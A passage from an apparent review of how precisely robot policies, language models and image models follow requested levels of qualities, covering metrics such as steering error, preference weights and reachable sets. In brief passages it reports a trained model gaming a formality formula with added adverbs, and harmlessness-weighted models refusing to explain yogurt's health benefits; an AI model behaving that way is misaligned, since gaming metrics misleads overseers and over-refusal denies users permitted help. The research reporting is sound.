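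People agreed well on most attributes. Three of the crowdworkers judged the same 100 pairs, and all three gave the same answer for speed in 84% of cases and for humanness in 72%. Excluding "equal" answers raised these figures to 99% and 86%. Humanness also needed the most data. With 800 training labels instead of 3,200, the network's accuracy on humanness fell from 88% to 79%, while its accuracy on the other attributes barely changed.

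### Did the robots match the requested strengths?

Dong and colleagues requested random strengths and measured the average absolute difference between the requested and achieved values. For Hopper with scripted labels, the error was below 0.1 in about 90% of trials but below 0.02 in only about 10%. They then plotted the share of trials below each error threshold and calculated the area under the curve; a larger area is better. With human labels, AlignDiff's area averaged 0.465 over the three robots, compared with 0.333 for the best alternative.

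However, the network that measures the achieved strength also selects AlignDiff's plans. If it wrongly rates a bouncy walk as fast, the planner can choose bouncy plans and still score well. The alternatives did not select plans this way, so the comparison may favour AlignDiff.

As a separate check, each method produced three videos with one attribute set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and human evaluators tried to put them in order. 424 people completed 2,160 questionnaires. The table shows how often they got the order right for methods trained on human labels. Random ordering would be right one time in six, but evaluators could also decline to rank a video, which lowers the score.

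| Robot | AlignDiff | Decision Transformer type | RvS type | Value-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95% | 33% | 0% | 16% |
| Walker | 94% | 3% | 5% | 59% |
| Humanoid | 66% | 28% | 22% | 0% |

AlignDiff's average accuracy fell from 85% with human labels to 74% with scripted labels, so human labels seem to have produced differences that people could see more easily. But the sorting test checks only the order of three widely spaced requests, so it would not detect a robot that moved too fast at every setting.

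In a third test, the closest to a response curve, Dong and colleagues plotted the requested strengths of speed and torso height against the actual values in the simulator, without relying on the scoring network. AlignDiff covered the range of behaviour in the data and filled some gaps in that range. They also changed both requests every 200 steps during an 800-step run. AlignDiff followed the expected values closely, while the other methods moved in the right direction but missed them.

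An attribute can also include more than its name suggests. With humanness at 0.5, the walking robot relied on one leg, as if the other were injured. At 0.1, the humanoid robot collapsed and convulsed. Crowdworkers comparing stride lengths were told to mark a robot as weaker if it was falling or shaking, so asking for a short stride may partly mean asking for unsteady walking.

### Several objectives at once

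Preference weights let users ask for a balance between goals, such as a robot's speed and its energy use. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) conditions a diffusion planner on such weights and on a target return for each goal. It calculates the returns from known reward functions, without human labels.

Requesting the highest return for every goal does not work, because a robot cannot run as fast as possible while using as little energy as possible. Yuan and colleagues therefore rescale each trajectory's returns relative to those of trajectories with similar goal weights. A request for 1 then means the best return in the data for roughly the same weighting. They measure performance by hypervolume, the size of the region of return combinations that the policy's results match or exceed. On Walker's expert data, rescaling raised the hypervolume from 2.7 million to 5.2 million.

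They also removed some preferences from the training data. When a user requested one of the missing preferences, the planner tended to generate the trajectory for the nearest preference in the data. To fix this, they added a second network, the slider, which learns how the planner's noise prediction changes with the preference weights. If the data contain a weight of 0.6 and the user wants 0.7, each denoising step uses the planner's prediction for 0.6 plus 0.1 times the slider's output.

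To test this, Yuan and colleagues measured the squared distance between the achieved returns and the predicted best returns for each missing balance. Their full method had the smallest distance on 10 of 12 expert datasets. It did worse than a simpler policy on the other two, from which they had removed the extreme preferences. On one of these, for Hopper, its distance was 2,420, compared with 1,370 for the simpler policy. Without the extremes, a policy has to extend a trend beyond the data, which is harder than filling a gap. The distance also depends on both control and skill, so a robot that strikes the right balance but performs poorly still gets a large distance.

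*Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports that the policy responded smoothly to changing weights in a small test. The policy balances a pole on a cart, and the weight trades off episode length against how often it switches actions.

### Moving towards a preference in rounds

A policy can also fulfil a request in a way that people dislike, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. One response is to fine-tune the policy. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) does this with demonstrations of a preferred style and examples of an unwanted one, such as a particular way of folding. Fine-tuning changes the policy's default behaviour but does not give users a new way to request something else.

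*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines fine-tuning with a learned condition. In each round, the robot performs a task many times, and the user selects the attempts they like best. One branch of the policy learns from the selected attempts and the other from all successful attempts so far. Guidance then amplifies the difference between the branches, and the resulting policy produces the attempts for the next round. The overshoot from strong guidance is useful here because it can produce new behaviour for the user to select.

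On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the height at which it carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and three more rounds raised it only to 20.4 cm. When the preference was for speed, five rounds of 30 attempts cut the time per task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds, but in simulation, pushing the behaviour further lowered success by 20 to 30%.

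The condition in this method means "more like the selected attempts", so it sets the direction of change but not the amount. A user who wants a height of 15 cm would have to stop the rounds at the right time or adjust the guidance scale.

### Measuring the effect of a condition directly

Most of these papers infer the effect of a condition from the resulting behaviour. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, measure it inside a robot policy that receives a positive or negative label, like the advantage labels in *π∗0.6*. They fix the camera image, the noisy action and the noise level, change only the label, and record how the predicted movement changes. Their measure is

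separability = B / (B + W),

where B is the difference between the labels' average effects and W is how much these effects vary from one situation to another. Supplying the label as text gave low separability. It was highest when the label rescaled the features in every layer of the movement generator, much like the separate path for returns that Tanaka and colleagues added to the Decision Transformer.

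Wang and colleagues also changed how the policy gets its labels. Earlier methods estimate progress at two moments, subtract the estimates and apply a threshold. In ALIGN, a network compares the camera images from the two moments and predicts the label directly. It learns from the order of frames in recordings. A pair counts as positive if the later image comes more than 30 frames after the earlier one. Against hand-annotated recordings, the F1 score, which combines missed and false positives, rose from 82.5% to 87.5% for stacking bowls and from 88.5% to 89.9% for hanging a key.

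With both changes, a real robot stacked the bowls in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 17 for the best earlier method of this kind. It hung the key in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 10. Ways of supplying the label that had higher separability generally had higher success rates.

Separability does not measure the size of the label's effect. If changing the label always moved the arm a tenth of a millimetre in the same direction, separability would be close to 1. It can also be low for a policy that uses the label well, if the better movement is to the left in one scene and to the right in another.

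## Language models asked for a particular mix of qualities

A person who asks a language model to rewrite a text usually wants some qualities to change by a certain amount and the others to stay the same. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model does both. It scores each quality from 0 to 1, so the original text z₀, the request z* and the result ẑ are points in the same space. The steering error is the straight-line distance from z* to ẑ.

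The miss has one part along the requested direction and another at right angles to it, which give two further measures:

miscalibration = part of the miss along the requested direction / size of the requested change

side effects = part of the miss at right angles / size of the actual change

Suppose a text scores 0.5 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, and the model returns a text with scores of 0.6 and 0.7. The result misses by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. The model made half of the requested change in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The side-effect score is the unrequested change in formality divided by the total change, which is 0.2/√(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.89.

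The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested direction of change and the actual one. That angle is about 63° here. The score depends only on direction, so if the only change is an unwanted one, a slight change scores as badly as a large one. A model that returns the text untouched has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1.

### A test with 2,048 requests

Chang and colleagues chose four qualities that simple formulas can measure: reading difficulty, formality, diversity of vocabulary, and length. The ends of each scale come from a collection of 8,303 texts. For reading difficulty, 0 is US school grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. For length, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509.

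They took 64 source texts from news, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes, and made 32 requests for each. Every request changed three of the four qualities by 0.1 to 0.7 and left the fourth alone. They sampled the requests evenly, because tests built from chat logs contain few unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter". The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. To avoid penalising a model because these words are vague, they rounded requests and results to the same steps.

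The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3 family, Qwen3, and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452 and GPT-4.1 had 0.429, compared with 0.770 for picking a random level of every quality. Returning each text unchanged would typically do better than random choice, because the error would equal the size of the requested change, usually between 0.6 and 0.7 before rounding. Llama therefore covered only about a third of the distance to the requested qualities.

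Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score of any model, 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of 46°. Moving in a random direction among four qualities would give a median of about 0.91. Larger models came closer to the right amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but side effects improved much less with size.

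### Qualities that change together

In ordinary writing, texts that are hard to read tend to be formal. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to change reading difficulty without changing formality, the two often rose together. Its median steering error was 0.404 when asked to move both qualities in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models had the same weakness. Formal texts in simple language are rare, so a model tends not to write them even when they would fit the request.

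The formulas do allow the two to change separately. The formality score depends on the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, while the school grade is

0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. It replaced short words with long ones, which raised the average from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables per word and the reading grade level by about 7. After further training on requests to change only one of the two qualities, the model used an average of 1.4 syllables per word, which added 3.5 grades, but shortened the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which subtracted 3.9. The post became more formal and slightly easier to read.

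Correlations in the source texts do not fully explain this entanglement. In a preliminary analysis, Chang and colleagues removed the effects of the source text and the request, then checked which qualities still changed together. Many of these correlations had the opposite sign from those in the source texts, which suggests that the model introduces some links of its own.

### Wording, repeated attempts and training

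Revising the prompt brought the amount of change closer to what was requested but did little to reduce side effects. The standard prompt warned Llama-3.1-8B not to change anything else. Removing this warning and adding specific editing advice lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The warning may have made the model too cautious, and it did not prevent unwanted changes.

Best-of-N sampling has the model write N versions and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1 with one attempt, and a side-effect score of 0.673, lower than any model's single attempt. The small model can produce better results than it usually does, but this does not show that it can steer its output toward the request, because picking the best of several varied texts would lower the error even if the variation were random.

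The method needs many attempts when good versions are rare. If one version in 100 is good enough, four attempts will include one 4% of the time, and 128 attempts will include one 72% of the time. In the experiment, each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The program also needs a formula for every quality, including those that should stay the same.

Reinforcement learning can make the good versions more common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the steering error as a penalty. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and changed one of the two in each request. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests on new texts. These averages are not comparable with the medians above, which come from harder requests.

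| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Training against miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Training against side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Training against steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model had few side effects mainly because it changed so little. Its miscalibration was close to 1, the score for leaving every text unchanged, and it copied 13% of the texts word for word. Training it to reduce the full steering error ended the copying and more than halved that error, while the side-effect score stayed about the same. Training it to reduce only one kind of error made the other worse.

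Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both qualities at once, which its training had not included. Before training, the side-effect score was 0.216 for changes in the same direction and 0.330 for changes in opposite directions. Afterwards the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap shrank almost entirely because side effects got worse on the easier, same-direction requests, though Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the two qualities more independently.

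Training a model on a formula can also teach it to satisfy the formula in odd ways. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model added adverbs and interjections, which lower the formality score. The added words lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33 and raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, although difficulty was not part of the request.

### Broad traits and exact wording

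A later benchmark, from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests how precisely a model can follow a request for a single trait. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language at three levels of detail. For example, a request might be to write more redundantly, to restate each point immediately in other words, or to include the exact characters "(i.e.,". A language model scores each answer from 0 to 4 for the trait, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which penalises a low score heavily, so scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 2.

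On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 3 at every level of detail, from broad traits to exact wording. Steering vectors did about as well for broad traits, but one common kind fell from 3.0 for those traits to 0.1 for exact wording. Prompting was less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 2.1 with an instruction alone and 3.2 with three examples when it had to include an exact language feature.

These results are consistent with the large errors in the rewriting test, because Xu and colleagues request one trait at a time and check that it appears. A model can therefore score well even if it adds too much of the trait or changes other qualities. They used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest OpenAI model in the rewriting test was GPT-4.1. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of those models' steering errors is unknown. In the rewriting test,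 model size alone did not remove side effects.

### Asking with weights

Instead of describing each change, a user can give weights that say how much each quality matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, describe the usual way to combine them during training:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

Each r is a score from a separate reward model, and the weights add up to 1. Training also subtracts a penalty β × KL, where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the strength of the penalty.

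The simplest method trains a separate model for every set of weights. Other methods serve many weightings with one model or a few:

- In the prompt: Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin the input with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." He and colleagues use special markers followed by the numbers.
- In the parameters: Rewarded Soups trains one model per quality and averages their parameters in the requested proportions. Panacea places the weights inside the network, where they scale parts of each layer.
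- In the output probabilities: multi-objective decoding runs one model per quality and mixes their predictions for every token.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) also uses the prompt but writes target scores there instead of weights, much as a Decision Transformer receives a target return.

A weight sets how much a quality counts relative to the others, not how much of it the reply should contain. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for humour, one point of humour is worth a quarter of a point of helpfulness. If adding jokes does not reduce helpfulness, the highest-scoring reply is as funny as possible, despite humour's low weight. A user who wants only a little humour cannot express that with weights of this kind.

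Choosing weights is also hard for users. Liu and colleagues give the example of balancing honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in an answer about a sensitive political topic. Their system predicts the weights from the prompt. It learns to do this from the reward scores of answers that people preferred, assuming that a preferred answer reflects a good balance. The predicted weights are a reasonable default, but they don't show what a particular user wants.

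### When a small change in weight changes everything

Suppose a model can divide 10 points between helpfulness and humour in any way. If x is the share that goes to helpfulness, the scores are 10x and 10(1 − x). With a weight of w on helpfulness, the total reward is

10wx + 10(1 − w)(1 − x).

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end. At w = 0.49, the best reply is all humour, and at w = 0.51 it is all helpfulness. In both cases, an even split scores 5 and the better extreme scores 5.1. At w = 0.5, every split scores the same, so the weights do not determine the split.

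The Pareto front is the set of results where one quality can improve only if another gets worse. Here it is a straight line. If it bent inwards, so that an even compromise scored only 4 on each quality, the model would not choose the compromise at any weight w. If it bent outwards, so that the compromise scored 7 on each, the model would choose it for any w between 0.3 and 0.7 and an extreme otherwise.

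Equal steps in weight do not give equal steps in output, even on a smoothly rounded front. If the front is a quarter circle, the best result for each weight w has scores in the ratio w to 1 − w, as a user might hope. But as w goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the largest distance between neighbouring results is 1.8 times the smallest.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens the jump. Suppose half of that model's replies are purely helpful, with scores of 1 and 0, and half purely funny, with scores of 0 and 1. Exact training then makes the share of helpful replies equal to

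1 / (1 + exp(−(2w − 1)/β)).

| Weight on helpfulness | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 73% | 55% |
| 0.7 | over 99.9% | 88% | 60% |
| 1.0 | nearly 100% | 99% | 73% |

With a weak penalty, almost all of the change happens between 0.4 and 0.6. A strong penalty makes the steps more even but narrows the range, so a user who cares only about helpfulness still gets a funny reply 27% of the time. Each reply is still either entirely helpful or entirely funny, whatever the average.

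In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) derive a general formula for how fast the result moves along the front as the weight changes. When there is a single choice to make, as in the example, the speed is 1/β times the variance of r₁ − r₂ across the model's current replies, times a factor between 0.71 and 1. If r₁ − r₂ is the same for every reply, the variance is 0 and changing the weight has no effect. In the example, the variance is largest and the share changes fastest when the two types of reply are equally common.

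Their method trains a model at each of several evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, and adds them up to estimate how far along the front each weight leads. It then picks new weights whose results should be evenly spaced along the front and continues training. The same estimates could be used to convert a user's request for a point 30% of the way along the front into a weight.

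Jiang and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that summarised Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. The largest gap between neighbouring results averaged 5.89 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights, and 2.93 times with adjusted weights. The second ratio varied widely (standard deviation 5.35) because a few unusual gaps can change it greatly. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30 with the adjusted weights.

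Real fronts can be less orderly than these examples. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) varied linear weights in a language-model task and found that the results moved along the front in a "highly irregular" way. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during training to reach trade-offs that fixed weights cannot. It reports better trade-offs and fewer training steps, but these results do not show whether users get the mix they asked for.

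### Pulling rewards towards the weights

He and colleagues add a second goal to the weighted sum. Their method penalises the model when the mean squared difference between its average scores and the weights exceeds a threshold. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and both scores are 0.5, the mean squared difference is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2, or 0.04. This penalty encourages a mix even where the weighted sum alone would favour an extreme.

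The penalty turns the weights into target scores, so the scale of the rewards matters. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, scores of 1.4 and 0.6 are in the requested ratio, but their mean squared difference from the weights is 0.29. The penalty therefore discourages these scores, even though the weighted sum encourages them. Training adjusts the balance between the two goals at each step.

In the simulated task of catching fish or gathering wood, a single model trained this way came close to each requested ratio. Separate policies trained on the weighted sum mostly favoured one activity, as expected from the straight-line example. However, Jiang and colleagues found that the weighted sum gave fairly even results on the same task, with the largest gap 1.75 times the smallest. Their analysis includes a penalty like the one in the table above, which may explain the difference.

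He and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure whether language models' results came out in the same order as the weights. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Their method scored a perfect 1.00 for both humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. RiC scored 0.78 for humour against helpfulness, with 6 of 55 pairs in the wrong order. Separately trained models also scored 1.00, but on five weightings rather than eleven.

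Like any rank correlation, tau ignores the size of the steps, so it would also be 1.00 for the example with β = 0.05, where most of the change happens around a weight of 0.5. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports that reward scores shift in the requested direction as the weights change from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. This result is likewise evidence about the direction of the shift, not its size.

### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

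A model that accepts any weights for the qualities has to be trained on a selection of them, and Lee and colleagues found that the selection affects the range of trade-offs the model can produce. When they trained mostly on balanced weights, the model covered a wide range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but only a narrow range between humour and helpfulness. Training mostly on extreme weights restored the latter range.

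The MAESTRO method adjusts the choice of weights during training. It samples weights from a distribution, generates replies, and shifts the distribution towards weights with low total rewards. The model then trains on weights from the new distribution, and the cycle repeats. However, a low total reward does not always mean the model is doing badly. In the straight-line example, a perfect model scores 10 with all the weight on one quality and 5 with equal weights, so the method would tend to keep choosing balanced weights even when the model had nothing left to learn from them.

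On BeaverTails, a dataset of potentially harmful questions, MAESTRO's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.6, compared with 9.5 for the best alternative. Its lowest total reward at any tested weighting was 0.76, compared with 0.41. These two figures measure how good the trade-offs are. Training MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, while training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 102. Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served weights, but note that this gap can be small when a model ignores the weights.

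In other tests, the model does respond to the weights. When someone asks which animals they can hunt for fun, the model lists animals if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights it adds advice to check local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses to answer. Lee and colleagues also gave a trained model weights for a pair of qualities it had not been trained on together. Its results covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the base model, Llama-2-7B, which had the same prompts but not this training. The base model hardly responded to the percentages, so a model that can follow a described trait may still be unable to use numerical weights.

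When two qualities barely conflict, changing the weights may have no effect. With one pair of reward models for summaries, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. One response may be nearly the best for every weighting, so this similarity is not necessarily a failure to follow the weights.

The model can also follow the weights and still give users something they did not want. On another dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model for harmlessness gave such refusals high scores, while a second reward model, not used in training, gave them low scores. All the methods Lee and colleagues tested had this problem because they learned from the same reward model.

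### Adding one direction per quality

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, lets users mix changes to the model's parameters. The method learns one change for helpfulness and another for verbosity, and the user sets how much of each to add:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ_help + λ₂τ_verb.

Here θ₀ stands for the original parameters, and the two τ terms are the learned changes. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ do not have to add up to 1, so a user can increase both.

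With ordinary training, such changes may not combine predictably, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Erdogan therefore trains each change on a linear approximation of the network around θ₀. In this approximation, doubling λ₁ doubles its effect on the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities. The effect on the finished text can still be uneven, because probabilities are not proportional to these scores and changing one token can alter everything after it.

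The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 test prompts. Verbosity was hard to change, so Erdogan fixed λ₁ at 1 and raised λ₂ up to 5. The results moved smoothly along the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity. When Erdogan instead added changes from ordinary training, some settings caused a sudden jump or a collapse in helpfulness. The evidence for smoothness is plotted curves. Erdogan did not measure how evenly the results were spaced or whether qualities other than helpfulness and verbosity also changed.

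## What a user can reach by asking

The steering error of Chang and colleagues measures how far a text differs from the request, but does not identify the cause. The model may be unable to produce a text with the requested qualities, in which case only a more capable model will help. It may also be able to produce such a text but not do so when asked, and a better way of asking may then be enough.

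### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, give each cause its own term. Suppose a score expresses how well an output suits a particular user. Let r_all be the best score of any possible output, r_model the best score among the outputs the model can produce, and r_user the score of the output the user ends up with. Then

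r_all − r_user = (r_all − r_model) + (r_model − r_user).

The first difference on the right is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Say a user wants a picture of a particular kitchen, and a perfect picture would score 10. If the model's best possible picture scores 8 and the user's prompts lead to one that scores 5, the producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3.

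A model can have a small steerability gap and still be useless. If it can make only one image, every user gets the best image it can make, so the gap is zero, but hardly anyone wants that image. Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this by restricting Stable Diffusion 3.5 to a few random seeds, the numbers that determine the noise an image starts from. With fewer seeds, users came closer to their goals, but the model became worse at matching images from other systems.

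### Reproducing a model's own image

Measuring the steerability gap requires a goal that the tester knows and that the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues get one by sampling an image from the model, showing it to a person, and asking that person to recreate it with the same model. The producibility gap is then zero, because the model has already made the image.

The test covered ten image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. The 277 participants worked on 554 goal images. They had five attempts at each and saw every result before writing the next prompt. Other people then rated the results and said they would have been unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%.

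Revising the prompt helped only modestly. Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Vague prompts were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, raters thought the participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from that prompt.

A participant's best attempt was 23% closer to the goal than the first, according to DreamSim, an automatic measure of image similarity. Some of that gain comes from having several tries. To measure how much, Vafa and colleagues had a language model reword first prompts without any information about the images. These rewordings achieved 52% of the human improvement with as many attempts as the participants had, and 87% with 20 attempts. DreamSim picked the best result in each case, so a user who tried this would still have to look through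 all the images to find the best one.

The test is stricter than most everyday use because a goal image contains many details that a real user would not care about. The same prompt also gives a different image with each seed, but letting participants choose the seed made no significant difference.

A smaller study covered five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants saw a news headline and a restyled version written by the model, then tried to prompt the model to reproduce the restyled version. Their prompts could not contain words from that version, which ruled out some natural ways of asking. Raters were very satisfied with 18% of the results and preferred the last attempt to the first 47% of the time, no better than chance.

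*The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) uses a similar procedure but replaces the participant with a model. The model describes an image, sees what another model generates from the description, and sends corrections until it accepts the result.

### Reachable and controllable sets

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask which values of a measurable property a user's requests can produce at all, whereas the reproduction test measures how close people come to particular goals. They borrow two terms from control theory. The reachable set contains every value that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point, such as the opening of a conversation. The controllable set contains the values reachable from all starting points or, in the version they use in practice, from at least 90% of them.

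Nobody can try every prompt, so they estimate these sets by sampling. They divide the property's range into N bins, send m random requests, and record which bins the replies fall into. If a bin receives at least a share p of replies in the long run, the chance that all m replies miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this chance below δ requires

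m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

With 10 bins and 5% for both p and δ, this is log 0.005 / log 0.95 = 103.3, so 104 requests are enough. The theorem also requires at least as many requests as bins. Estimating a controllable set takes many more requests, because the estimates for many starting points must all be right at once. With the same 10 bins, a 90% threshold and 5% for the other settings, the paper's formulas require about 200 requests from each of about 60 starting points, or more than 12,000 conversations.

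The formula can be used without knowing how the model works, but the guarantee applies only to the kind of requests in the sample. The test may count a value as unreachable if reaching it takes an unusual prompt. Changing the set of conversation openings or the way of scoring replies would require a new test.

### Formality and object counts

Cheng and colleagues asked three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a formality between 0 and 1, which a neural network then scored. If a story missed the requested value, an automatic message told the model whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured values. Without examples, no model covered the whole range within five turns, and all three tended towards formal text. When the first request included five example sentences with their scores, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range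 by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate, with a median error of 0.09.

The feedback did not make the models settle on the requested level of formality. They often overshot it, most visibly Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B when given examples.

Larger models covered more of the range, but their accuracy improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. Without examples, Qwen3-14B missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random formality. Its stories did become more formal as the requested formality rose, but a model that ignored the request and always wrote at 0.5, the middle of the range, would also miss by 0.25.

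A request for "65% formality" is hard to meet partly because the number has no agreed meaning, so the model has to infer the scorer's scale. Scored examples show the scale, and sometimes one already scores close to the target. When the user asked for about 26% formality, Qwen3-4B took the example scored 25% and extended it slightly.

Success on one property did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B always gave an even or odd number as requested, but when asked for sentences with a particular average word length, it covered only 7% of the range and often fell back on stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox.

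Cheng and colleagues asked image models to draw a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, on a white background. They tested 80 kinds of object and counted the results with an automatic detector. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Always drawing ten objects would give an average error of 5.2, so the requested number did influence FLUX-s's output, though not precisely.

### Coverage without accuracy

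Cheng and colleagues also asked image models for specific levels of colour saturation, from 0% to 100%. FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1. Saturation varied for reasons other than the request, so the models rarely produced the level requested.

Suppose a model returns 0.5 when asked for 0, 1 when asked for 0.5, and 0 when asked for 1. Its outputs cover all three values, but none matches the request. If the pattern is stable, a user who knows it can ask for 0.5 to get 1, much as Wachi and colleagues searched for the target return that gave the desired result. If the output varies at random, the user can only keep trying.

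A model can also be accurate on average without full coverage. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed after too many of the conversation openings to count as controllable.

A strong correlation between what is requested and what is produced can also be misleading, because the errors may still be large. *FATE-5* (2026) compares ways of setting five personality traits in a language model to requested levels, and measures the results with a questionnaire. With prompts alone, the measured level often correlated strongly with the request, but the typical errors on three models were 20.7, 18.0 and 25.4 points. With no control, the error was about 28.9 points, the same as a constant answer of 50 would give if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The paper's own method raised the correlations to between 0.97 and 0.99 and substantially reduced the errors.

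### Larger numbers and newer image models

Newer image models still have trouble with large numbers of objects. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested five open models and had people who hadn't seen the request count the objects in each image. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, the count was exactly right in 0% to 21% of images, depending on the model.

A model with a low exact score may be ignoring the number or following it loosely. To tell which, Yue and Vance change the number while keeping the object and the starting noise the same, and check whether the larger request gives more objects. The middle columns show how often it did, leaving out pairs with equal counts. If the number had no effect, the larger request would give more objects in about 50% of these pairs.

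| Model | Larger request gave more, 2–8 | Larger request gave more, 12–25 | Exact count, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

For requests of 12 to 25, a simulated artist who follows the number loosely would produce the exact count in only 5% to 7% of images but get the order right 72% to 80% of the time. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image are in the latter range, so they follow large numbers approximately. The first two models hardly follow them at all. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, asking for a different large number changed the count about as much as changing the seed did, and in no consistent direction. These comparisons use only 16 kinds of object, so the margins of error are wide (43% to 69% for Stable Diffusion, 65% to 90% for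 Qwen-Image).

Average relative error is not a reliable measure of whether a model follows the requested number. A model that drew 16 objects for every request above ten would have an average relative error of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the looser of two simulated artists who follow the number.

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, including commercial systems such as Gemini, Midjourney and Grok, on requests for up to 100 objects. The score is 1 minus the relative error. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 for requests of 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100.

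These scores probably understate how well the systems count in ordinary use. The automatic count weights each object by the detector's confidence, so ten objects found with 80% confidence count as eight. Half of the prompts also specify flaws such as blurred, cropped or merged objects. For the largest numbers, even human counters often disagreed. OpenAI's images date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, so they are weak evidence about its current image models.

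### Examples in place of a description

If describing the desired result does not produce it, a user can supply examples of what they mean, give feedback on how the last attempt missed, or choose among several results. Choosing requires only that the user recognise which result is better.

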